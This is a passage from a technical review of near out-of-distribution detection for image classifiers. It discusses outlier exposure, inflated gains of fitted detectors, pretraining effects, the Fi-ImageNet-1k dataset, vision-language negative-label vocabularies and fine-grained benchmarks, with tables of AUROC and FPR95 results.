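Suitable near outliers are hard to collect, so researchers also generate them. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unknowns. An earlier method trained an image generator to produce examples close to the classifier's decision boundary. These examples worked better than noise, but not as well as a large, varied collection of real images.

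Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), from 2022, generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, draws many vectors from it, and keeps the least likely ones. The network then learns to separate these vectors from the features of real images.

In many dimensions, vectors sampled from the edge of a Gaussian are only slightly further from the mean than typical ones. With 512 uncorrelated features of variance 1, a typical vector lies about 22.6 from the class mean, and the least likely vector in a thousand lies about 24.8 away, or 10% further. Its extra squared distance of about 105 is spread over all 512 directions, about 0.2 in each, whereas an unseen gull might differ strongly in two or three. Training on the sampled vectors also can't make the network detect leg colour if its features don't already represent it.

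Dream-OOD, from 2023, generates whole images. It maps known images into the space that a text-to-image diffusion model uses for class names, samples points at the edge of each class in that space, and has the diffusion model turn them into pictures. A classifier trained on these pictures can learn new features at every layer. However, a generated image may still belong to a known class, or the classifier may learn to recognise generated images rather than unfamiliar ones.

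### How outlier exposure fares as benchmarks grow

Open-set recognition tests detectors on near unknowns by splitting one dataset's classes into known and unknown. Yang and colleagues describe the usual splits, such as six known and four unknown classes for CIFAR-10, and 20 known and 180 unknown for TinyImageNet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares methods from both fields on both kinds of test. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum-logit score on a ResNet-18. Outlier exposure used 300,000 random images.

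| Known and unknown classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six other datasets | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, split by class | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes, ten from CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 99.3% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| TinyImageNet, split by class | 81.3% | 80.2% |

Outlier exposure clearly helped detect near unknowns on CIFAR, but not on TinyImageNet, the hardest of these tests. Outlier exposure also lowered the full CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%, but it slightly raised accuracy on the three smaller CIFAR tasks and left it unchanged on TinyImageNet.

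Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well at OOD detection usually do well at open-set recognition too. One exception is the gradient-based score GradNorm. After outlier exposure, it had the best average on the six other datasets, at 99.4%, but reached only 60.6% on TinyImageNet.

They then used larger images and a ResNet-50, and tested on both the easy and the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The outliers came from Places, a collection of scene images, or from YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr. Each cell gives the AUROC, in percent, of the maximum-logit score, first for easy unknowns and then for hard ones.

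| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

On hard ImageNet classes, outlier exposure improved detection by half a point when the outliers came from Places, but worsened it by 2.5 points when they came from YFCC15M. For birds, cars and aircraft, it made detection worse in all twelve comparisons. Training on far outliers can therefore worsen detection, rather than just leave the boundary between similar classes unchanged.

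Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the distance between the training outliers and the test unknowns. They measured how far each unknown image lies from its nearest outliers in feature space, and AUROC fell as this distance grew. A second distance measure gave the same result. The outliers were close to the unknowns in the small benchmarks but not consistently in the large ones. CIFAR-10 provides more direct evidence. Replacing the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M made outlier exposure less effective, even though the known classes were the same.

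Overlap with the known classes may matter as well as distance. YFCC15M's millions of Flickr photographs probably include known birds, cars and aircraft, and training on those as outliers would make the classifier less certain about its own classes. This could explain why YFCC15M did worse than Places, even though the scenes in Places seem less like an unseen bird. The DAL method tries to depend less on the choice of outliers by training on the worst case within a fixed distance of them, but that distance still has to be large enough to reach the real unknowns.

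Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy because these scores depend on the length of the feature vector, which tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images. With ordinary training, however, the maximum logit beat softmax by at most 0.2 points at detecting new classes in the ImageNet and bird tests. It led by 6.2 points on ImageNet-R, but that dataset contains only known classes, so the lead reflects more false alarms.

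### Learning the dataset instead of the new class

Some post-hoc detectors also use unknown images, either to choose a constant or to fit a combination of scores. Researchers usually check such a fit on other images from the same OOD dataset, which can be misleading. For example, if every unknown gull in a dataset was photographed through the same dirty lens, a detector could learn to recognise the dirt. It would then pass a test on other images from that dataset but fail on gulls from anywhere else.

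Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a detector's apparent gain disappears when the whole dataset is new. They split the known images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Both of their protocols test the detector on $B$ and $t_b$:

| Protocol | Images used to fit the detector |
|---|---|
| Within-dataset | $A$ and $t_a$ |
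| Hold-out | $A$ and the first half of every OOD dataset except $t$ |

The inflation is the difference in AUROC, averaged over the datasets. Lee and Kang measured it for 11 ImageNet networks on the five OpenOOD datasets and for six CIFAR-100 architectures on six datasets.

Their baseline, VarRatio, uses no unknown images and has no constant to tune. If $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed from features of unit length, the score is

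$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

In the MahaVar example, the known gull (distances of 20, 90 and 95) scores −4.1. The unseen gull (distances of 20, 40 and 45) scores −1.8, which is more suspicious.

The next table compares VarRatio with detectors fitted to unknown images. Each cell gives the within-dataset AUROC and then the hold-out AUROC, in percent. The 13 measures include the distance to the nearest class, the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits.

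| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on OpenOOD's validation dataset | 89.4 / 89.4 | 80.7 / 80.7 |
| Linear fit to 13 measures | 92.1 / 90.2 | 85.2 / 80.4 |
| Neural network on the same 13 measures | 93.4 / 89.8 | 87.6 / 79.8 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |

The linear fit to all features seems almost perfect on ImageNet, but its 9.8-point gain over VarRatio shrinks to 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so a developer would do better without the fit.

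The difference is larger at the usual 95% threshold, where the linear fit missed 5% of unknowns in the within-dataset test on ImageNet and 35% in the hold-out test. On CIFAR-100, it missed 26% and 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio.

### Why the gains don't transfer

Ordinary overfitting, in which a detector with too many parameters memorises individual images, doesn't explain these results. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 measures fixed and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the hold-out AUROC fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%.

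Inflation depends more on whether the detector can tell which known classes an image resembles. To test this, Lee and Kang fitted one detector to the list of distances from an image to every class, and another to the same list sorted from smallest to largest. The unsorted list shows which classes the image is close to, while the sorted list shows only that it is close to some class. A detector fitted to the unsorted list can therefore learn to flag anything near "sea lion", which helps on a dataset full of seals but not on one full of doughnuts. Inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the unsorted list, and 3.1 and 6.8 with the sorted list.

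For linear detectors, a formula predicts the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average features of known images to those of dataset $t$, with each direction scaled by its normal variation. A detector fitted to $t$ points along $\Delta_t$, and one fitted to the other datasets points along their average shift. If the angle between the two directions is $\theta_t$, the hold-out detector separates known from unknown images less well by

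$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

This is a difference in $d$, the number of standard deviations between the two groups of scores. If the shift has length 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, $d$ falls from 3 to 1.5 and the AUROC falls from 98% to 86%. If trucks and unseen gulls differ from known gulls in perpendicular directions, a detector fitted to trucks does no better than chance at telling unseen gulls from known ones.

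The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses across 274 combinations of network and input. The formula needs only the images used for fitting, so a developer can estimate the inflation in advance. It assumes that known and unknown images have the same covariance, and it tended to overestimate the loss for the widest fits.

More varied outliers reduce the problem. With unsorted distances, the hold-out detector's average AUROC on ImageNet rose from 84.8% when it used one other dataset to 90.1% when it used four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0% with one other dataset to 76.1% with five. Performance was still improving when the last available dataset was added.

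### Inflation on near and far datasets

An appendix gives the inflation for each dataset. For the linear fit to all features on ImageNet, it was larger for near unknowns:

| Dataset | Group | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 15.1 points |
| NINCO | Near | 7.6 points |
| iNaturalist | Far | 3.8 points |
| Textures | Far | 7.0 points |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 2.8 points |

Inflation averaged 11.4 points on the near datasets and 4.5 on the far ones, but SSB-hard accounts for most of this difference, and the pattern depends on the fit. With 13 random directions in feature space, inflation averaged 8.0 points on near datasets and 12.9 on far ones. For CIFAR-100, the appendix has no breakdown of the full linear fit, but with a fit to 13 directions drawn from the unsorted distances, inflation was 20.9 points on CIFAR-10, 11.3 on TinyImageNet, and between 17 and 20 on the four far datasets.

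The within-dataset AUROC averages 98.9% over five datasets, so it must be at least 94.5% on SSB-hard, since no dataset can exceed 100%. A detector that scores the known classes in SSB-hard like other known images could reach at most 79%, so the fitted detector must have flagged many images of known classes because of the dataset they came from.

After subtracting the inflation, the hold-out AUROC on SSB-hard is between 79.4% and 84.9%. VarRatio averages 76.4% there, so at least three points of the gain carry over from the other datasets. Some of this gain may still not come from detecting new classes, because all the known images come from ImageNet's validation set and a detector could pass the hold-out test by recognising the style of that set.

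### What published gains can show

Many published post-hoc scores require tuning at most one constant, and choosing it on a designated validation dataset did not inflate measured performance on average. But when a paper fits a direction or a combination of scores to an OOD dataset and tests it on the same dataset, the gain is not evidence that the detector will recognise other unknown classes.

The directions Li and colleagues selected failed to transfer between datasets. They also fitted and tested their linear oracle on the same dataset, so part of its high AUROC may come from recognising the source of the images. If so, the networks' features may contain less information about new classes than the oracle results suggest.

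Lee and Kang tested detectors fitted to existing networks. They didn't test outlier exposure, which changes the network itself. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their training outliers separate from the test datasets, so their gains don't depend on training on the test data. But separate datasets can still be similar, and Wang and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the training outliers become less similar to the test datasets. A gain on near unknowns is therefore more convincing if it holds for several sets of training outliers, including some that don't resemble the test images.

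The within-dataset result is still the relevant one for a developer who knows which unknown classes to expect and has examples of them, as in few-shot outlier exposure on pretrained transformers. For example, if a bird classifier will often encounter a gull species that isn't one of its classes, the developer can train it on photographs of that gull. The photographs should preferably come from several sources so that the classifier doesn't learn to detect features of a particular camera instead of the gull.

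## Large pretrained models and class names

A few photographs of an unseen gull aren't enough to train a network from scratch, but a developer can use them with a network already trained on millions of other images. Such pretraining also improves near-OOD detection when the developer has no photographs of the unknown classes. This improvement is hard to judge because the pretraining images may have included the "unknown" classes.

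### Pretraining on ImageNet-21K

In 2021, the best published AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 as the known data was about 85%, while several detectors came close to 99% on images of house numbers. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan raised the result on CIFAR-10, the near case, to 96% in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100 and applied the plain Mahalanobis distance, a method from three years earlier.

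They repeated the experiment with other networks pretrained on the same collection. The table gives percentages.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| ViT-B/16 combined with a ResNet-50 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |

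The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was 5.4 points lower, so pretraining data alone don't explain the gain. Pretraining labels also contributed. At about the same accuracy, a ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels whose fine-tuning was stopped early.

Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimated a human AUROC of 96%, even though they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At 32 by 32 pixels, some of these images are hard for anyone to recognise.

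### Adding a few unknown images

The same study tested few-shot outlier exposure, which uses between one and 100 images of each unknown class. It trains a small classifier on the pretrained network's features, with one output for each known class and one for each unknown class. The OOD score is the probability that remains after adding up the known classes:

$$S_{\text{few}}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} p_c(x)$$

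Ordinary outlier exposure instead trains the classifier to be uncertain about outliers. The method repeats the few unknown images because the known classes would otherwise dominate training. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a single image of an unknown class appears 500 times.

The next table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data.

| Images per unknown class | Network not fine-tuned | Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
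|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

The fine-tuned network reached 96.2% without any unknown images. Adding ten, one from each CIFAR-10 class, closed about two thirds of the gap to 100%.

The last row also shows that the two datasets can overlap only slightly. No classifier can beat the best possible test, so overlap accounts for at most 0.3 points of any detector's shortfall on this pair. The diffusion-based detector DUO had an AUROC of 65.7% here, so almost all of its shortfall has other causes.

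However, the training images come from the same ten classes as the test images, so the results don't show that ten photographs of one gull species would help detect a different one.

### Did the network already know the unknown classes?

ImageNet-21K contains labelled photographs of dogs, cats and trucks, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. The 96% result therefore comes from a network that had already learned to recognise many of the classes treated as unknown. The problem is at least as serious for SSB-hard, whose classes come from ImageNet-21K.

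Zhang and colleagues keep the classes of OOD training images separate from those of OOD test images, because any overlap would turn detection into ordinary classification. The first version of their benchmark had such an overlap. They also evaluate CLIP and DINOv2, which they exempt from the rule that a classifier trains on the known data.

The direct test of the objection is to remove the unknown classes from the pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet with one pretrained without those classes. Removing them made only a marginal difference, some of which could come from having less training data. However, the task was to sort images into new classes, not to flag them as out-of-distribution.

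*OpenPatch* (2023) reports a similar experiment on detecting unknown 3D objects. Removing all test-related classes from the pretraining data lowered performance slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller training set. Neither experiment used near-OOD photographs, for which a network might benefit more from having seen the exact class.

Fort and colleagues tested detection of near inputs on bacterial DNA. They pretrained a transformer by hiding 15% of the letters in DNA sequences and having it predict them. The pretraining data included bacteria discovered up to 2016, but the unknown classes in the test were all discovered later. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Exposure to the test classes can't explain this gain, although the change of architecture might explain part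 of it. After pretraining, detection also depended more clearly on the genetic distance between an unknown class and its nearest known one.

Results on ImageNet suggest the opposite. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on a range of pretrained networks. One network, EVA02-L, is a vision transformer that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and was then trained with labels on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet. Another, DINOv3-7B, was pretrained without labels on a much larger collection of images, and the researchers then added only a linear layer trained on ImageNet.

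The table gives the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 detectors achieved. Here and in the rest of the section, FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted as known.

| Unknown images | Taken from ImageNet-21K | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Yes | 33.1% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Yes | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet-O | Yes | 18.0% | 30.6% |
| NINCO | Mostly not | 16.9% | 18.1% |
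| OpenImage-O | No | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Textures | No | 21.2% | 22.4% |

EVA02-L leads by 13 to 20 points on the datasets from ImageNet-21K and by less than three on the others. One would expect this if training on the labels of the unknown classes helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks also differ in design and the gap was larger on two further datasets from other sources, with EVA02-L ahead by 9 points on Species and DINOv3-7B ahead by 7 on Places.

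How much the objection matters depends on what "unknown" means in the application. If the unseen gull is an ordinary species missing from the classifier's list, earlier exposure is a real advantage and a developer should use it. If nobody had described the species when the network was trained, the advantage disappears, and a result on SSB-hard would overstate how well the network detects such species.

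Pretraining still helps on average when the test images are harder. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining lowered FPR95 on their new dataset by 1.3 to 10.7 points, with a mean of 4.7. Bitterwolf and colleagues had also found that more pretraining data generally helps, but that the type of pretraining has a strong effect.

### Unknown images inside ImageNet

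The new dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled as known classes. An earlier project, ReImageNet, reannotated all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Its annotators marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain".

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked all 2,597 again, using five kinds of evidence for each image:

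- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, which could choose one of the 1,000 classes or answer that none of them fitted
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a VLM ranked closest to the image
- the known classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen in place of the original label

GPT-5.4's answers only informed the annotators, so the study doesn't measure how reliably such a model recognises that no listed class fits.

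Two annotators judged each image separately. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they excluded the image unless all three reached the same verdict. The annotators counted an image as unknown only if it contained nothing from a known class and they could name what it showed.

They accepted 655 images as unknown, found a known class in 962 and excluded 980 as ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside all the classes, 197 contained an object from a known class.

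The 655 images cover 522 classes. Just over half of the images show something closely related to the labelled class, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others share only a shape or setting with the labelled class, such as a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

The next table compares the dataset with earlier ones, using EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors for each dataset and measure. IN1k-OOD was the hardest of these earlier datasets.

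| Unknown images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| SSB-hard, 208 images without known classes | 24.0% | 94.4% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k has a slightly better AUROC than IN1k-OOD, but its FPR95 is 17 points worse.

With 655 images, the margin of error on the FPR95 is just under four points. That is small compared with the gap between datasets, but the leading detectors differ by less than three points on any one network, so this test can't rank them. Of 30 classifiers, DINOv3-7B had the lowest FPR95, at 64.4%.

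These images are so hard largely because of how they entered the dataset. When researchers built ImageNet, people checked each photograph and accepted it as an example of its labeled class. The dataset therefore contains only unknown objects that someone has already mistaken for a known class. An average unseen species would probably be easier to detect, so 65% is not an estimate of how often detectors miss near unknowns in general.

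The images also come from the same collection as the known ones, so a detector can make little use of differences in style or resolution. Another likely cause is that ImageNet's training set went through the same process. If it contains black-footed cats labelled "lynx", the classifier has learned to accept them.

But the dataset shows how common such images are in a real collection, with 655 unknown images and 48,365 known ones. At the usual threshold, the best detector on EVA02-L would correctly flag about 229 of the unknown images and wrongly flag about 2,418 of the known ones, so roughly one in twelve flagged images would be unknown.

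### Detection with class names

A VLM can classify images without any training on the known classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It converts the image into a vector $h(x)$ and each class name into a vector $t$, all of length one, and compares them. A larger dot product means a better match. The detectors below use the exponential form

$$a(x,t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{h(x)^\top t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

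With this small $\tau$, an increase of 0.01 in the dot product multiplies $a$ by about 2.7.

The simplest zero-shot detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies the softmax score to the $C$ known names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} a(x,t_j)}$$

MCM has the same weakness as the ordinary softmax score. If "lynx" is the only known name that fits a black-footed cat reasonably well, that name receives almost all of the probability.

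Fort and colleagues showed that the choice of class names strongly affects how well CLIP detects unfamiliar images. With only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. When they added the ten CIFAR-10 names as possible answers and used the probability of those names as the OOD score, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. For images of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. The method needed no example images of the unknown classes, but the researchers had to know what those classes were to name them.

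### Hard and soft unknowns in theory

*A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) tries to explain when known class names are enough. It studies a vision-language model that learns one set of classes after another, and treats images from the other sets as unknown. Its simplified score is the highest dot product between an image and any known class name.

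Let $m$ be the average of this score for known images and $q$ its average for unknown ones. The score gap is $\gamma = m - q$. For a chosen margin $\eta$, unknown classes are soft if $\gamma \geq \eta$ and hard if $\gamma \leq \eta$. If $\nu$ is the sum of the variances of the two groups of scores, soft classes satisfy

$$\text{AUROC} \geq \frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2 + \nu}$$

Suppose the gap and the margin are both 0.05, and each group of scores has a standard deviation of 0.03. Then $\nu = 0.0018$, and the theorem guarantees an AUROC of at least 58%. If the scores followed normal distributions, the actual AUROC would be 88%. The guarantee is much lower because it must hold for distributions of any shape.

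The theorem about hard classes is less informative. It gives minimum shares of the known and unknown images that a detector accepts and shows that these two minimums are close, but the actual shares can still be far apart. For example, if the gap and the margin are both 0.01 and the standard deviations are 0.002, the unknown classes are both hard and soft, and the first theorem guarantees an AUROC of at least 93%. A small gap makes detection difficult only if the scores vary a lot relative to the gap.

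Sekeh and Wisell also derive a cause of small gaps. Let $\delta$ be one minus the average dot product between known images and their own names, and $\sigma$ one minus the average dot product between known and unknown images. Then

$$q \geq 1 - \left(\sqrt{\delta} + \sqrt{\sigma}\right)^2$$

If $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, unknown images match some known name with an average dot product of at least 0.6. For example, if photographs of lynxes match the word "lynx" and black-footed cats look like lynxes, then photographs of black-footed cats must also match "lynx".

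The bound is useful only when images closely match their class names. With $\delta = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it falls to −0.33, which rules out almost nothing. Sekeh and Wisell point out that $\delta$ is large in CLIP before further training because the model embeds images and text far apart. They ran no experiments and did not verify their assumptions about how the sets of classes relate to each other.

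They also prove that adding names to the known list can never lower the highest dot product. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts at least as many unknown images as before. Adding names to a separate list of unknowns has the opposite effect.

### Negative labels

NegLabel, a method from 2024, uses such a separate list. Its negative labels are names of things outside the known classes. Let $A_{\text{known}}(x)$ be the sum of $a(x,t)$ over all the known names, and $A_{\text{neg}}(x)$ the sum over all the negative labels. The OOD score is the negative labels' share of the total:

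$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{A_{\text{neg}}(x)}{A_{\text{known}}(x) + A_{\text{neg}}(x)}$$

(The published version measures the share of the known names instead, so it is one minus this score.)

Suppose the known names are "lynx" and "tabby cat", and the detector receives a photograph of a black-footed cat. One vocabulary contains two general words, and the other contains the names of two animals that resemble the known classes. A photograph of a lynx in the snow serves as a comparison. The dot products are invented.

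| Name | Vocabulary | Black-footed cat | Lynx in the snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | Known | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Tabby cat | Known | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Glacier | General | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Invoice | General | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Black-footed cat | Similar animals | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Caracal | Similar animals | 0.27 | 0.29 |

To compute the scores for the black-footed cat, we can divide every $a$ by the value for "lynx". The known names then add up to $1 + e^{-2} = 1.135$. The general words add only $e^{-8} + e^{-10} = 0.0004$, which gives a score of 0.03%. The similar animals add $e^{2} + e^{-1} = 7.757$, so their score is $7.757/8.892$, or 87%.

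The same calculation for the lynx gives 0.09% with the general words and 16% with the similar animals. The known lynx therefore looks more suspicious than the unknown cat when the general words are used, because the snow raises the score for "glacier", but the order is correct with the similar animals. If the list contained "caracal" but not "black-footed cat", the scores would be 24% for the unknown cat and 12% for the lynx, which is still the right order but much closer together.

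### Which vocabulary works best

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several vocabularies on eight VLMs. From NegLabel's own vocabulary, they used 5,000 WordNet entries, chosen for being unlike any known class name. As an alternative, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused categories, or siblings, for each known class, which left about 19,600 names after they removed those that were already ImageNet classes. They also tested EOE, which prompts a language model for 500 categories missing from the whole list of known classes and uses a slightly different score.

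The table gives the mean FPR95 of the eight VLMs, in percent.

| Names added to the known ones | Fi-ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 79.7 | 78.2 | 60.9 | 41.8 |
| EOE | 70.2 | 67.1 | 46.8 | 29.8 |
| WordNet | 74.6 | 62.3 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Generated siblings | 58.6 | 61.8 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| WordNet and siblings | 58.8 | 57.6 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| True names of the unknown classes | 13.8 | 22.9 | 5.3 | not available |

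WordNet entries hardly help on Fi-ImageNet-1k because NegLabel is designed to leave out names close to the known ones. The siblings beat both WordNet and EOE there on every VLM. But on iNaturalist's plants, the siblings miss 40.4% of unknowns, compared with 1.2% for WordNet. As with the scores designed for near inputs, a gain on near unknowns can come with a loss on far ones. Combining the vocabularies avoids most of this loss.

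With sibling class names as negative labels, SigLIP2-g, the strongest VLM in the study, had an FPR95 of 51.3%, compared with 64.4% for the best supervised classifier. Without negative labels, the lowest FPR95 it achieved with any score was 71.8%. The class names therefore added information that the standard scores had missed.

Two choices in the experiment may have inflated these results. The researchers used Fi-ImageNet-1k to choose the size of the WordNet vocabulary and the number of siblings, so neither result is a fully independent test. GPT-5.4 also supplied descriptions to the annotators who named the unknown images, and later generated the siblings. Images that GPT-5.4 could name may have been more likely to enter the dataset, which would favour a vocabulary from the same model.

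### What the true names show

The last row of the table is an oracle, because it uses the 522 verified names from the dataset. Using these names lowered the mean FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k to 13.8%, and five of the eight VLMs went below 10%, including SigLIP2-g at 6.0%. These models' features must therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the unknown images from the known ones.

The name oracle provides stronger evidence than the feature oracle of Li and colleagues, which fitted a classifier to unknown images and could have learned to recognise their source. The name oracle does not fit anything to images, and its known and unknown images come from the same collection.

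Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary is now the limiting factor, and that existing ways of generating one cover too few of the right names. But part of the 45-point gap between the siblings and the true names comes from the length of the lists. The oracle list has only 522 names, almost all of which match some unknown image, while the generated list has thousands that match no unknown image and may match known images instead.

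Their results show that extra names can worsen detection. When they merged ten generated lists, the number of siblings rose to about 74 per class, and the mean FPR95 rose from about 59% to 60.9%. The longer list can't have covered fewer of the true names, so the additional wrong names must have hurt detection more than any additional right ones helped. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the 45 points comes from coverage.

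The oracle also doesn't show that anyone could write the list in advance. A developer who knew all 522 names could add them to the classifier as ordinary classes, leaving little to detect. A general list works only to the extent that its author can guess what will appear.

Even a correct guess helps only if the VLM has learned what the named class looks like. It learns this from captioned images, so the exposure objection applies here too. The unknown classes are not on the list of known names, but the VLM's training data probably includes captioned photographs of many of them. A bird species that biologists first describe next year has no captions in today's training data and no name yet to put on a list.

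## Fine-grained images

Fine-grained classification means telling apart closely related classes, such as bird species. Most bird classifiers will receive images of species that the developer left out, and classifiers of butterflies, aircraft and plankton have the same problem. Almost every realistic unknown in a fine-grained task is near out-of-distribution.

### Why fine-grained tasks are exposed

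Closely related classes often differ only in small parts, such as the tip of a wing or a band on a bill. Photographs of a single class vary far more, because pose, light and distance change the whole image. The marking that identifies a known bird may not be visible from behind. The detector must therefore accept a known bird when its marking is hidden and still flag an unknown bird with the wrong marking.

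Unknown inputs are also likely to come from sibling classes, meaning classes in the same group as the known ones. For example, a camera at a gull colony is more likely to photograph an unfamiliar species of gull than a truck.

Different plankton species can look almost alike, and a single species can change shape over its life cycle or with its environment (Han, He and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*). Rare species also have few training images.

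Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish two gull species. Species A has black wing tips and a plain bill, and species B has grey wing tips and a banded bill. An unseen species C has A's black wing tips and B's banded bill. We can write each marking as +1 if it looks like A's, −1 if it looks like B's, and 0 if it is hidden. The difference between the two logits is then a weighted sum of these two values.

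The table shows the top softmax probability for a classifier that gives each marking a weight of 2 and for one that gives the wing tips 3.5 and the bill 0.5.

| Photograph | Wing tips, bill | Equal weights | Mostly wing tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, clear view | +1, +1 | 98% | 98% |
| Species A, bill hidden | +1, 0 | 88% | 97% |
| Species A, wing tips hidden | 0, +1 | 88% | 62% |
| Unseen species C | +1, −1 | 50% | 95% |

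Both classifiers name all these photographs of species A correctly. If the wing tips are nearly always visible, training does little to favor equal weights. But only the classifier with equal weights flags the unseen gull as suspicious. The other assigns higher confidence to the unseen gull than to a known gull with hidden wing tips.

A distance score could still detect species C, because C differs from each known species by 2 in one marking, while hiding a marking changes a known bird by only 1. This works only if the network's features still record the bill, and training may have discarded that information.

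### Mixture Outlier Exposure

In 2021, most tests of OOD detection used coarse classes, such as those of CIFAR-10. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues built four larger, fine-grained tests from public datasets in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021). They withheld some classes from each dataset as near unknowns and used images from the other three datasets as far unknowns. They repeated this with three random splits of each dataset.

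| Dataset | Known classes | Withheld classes | Training images per known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 55 | About 37 |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | About 47 |
| Cars | 150 | 46 | About 38 |
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | About 60 |

(The paper's overview gives 12 withheld aircraft, but its class lists contain ten.)

Fine-grained classes also make it clearer which inputs count as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues question whether a classifier trained on "cat" should flag a leopard or call it a cat. If each label is a single species, the classifier should flag any new species.

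Each classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one task. At the usual threshold, the softmax score detected 69% of the far unknowns shown to the bird classifier, but only 22% of the unseen birds. Depending on the dataset, the energy score detected 7 to 12 percentage points more of the far unknowns than softmax did, and 1 to 12 points fewer of the near ones.

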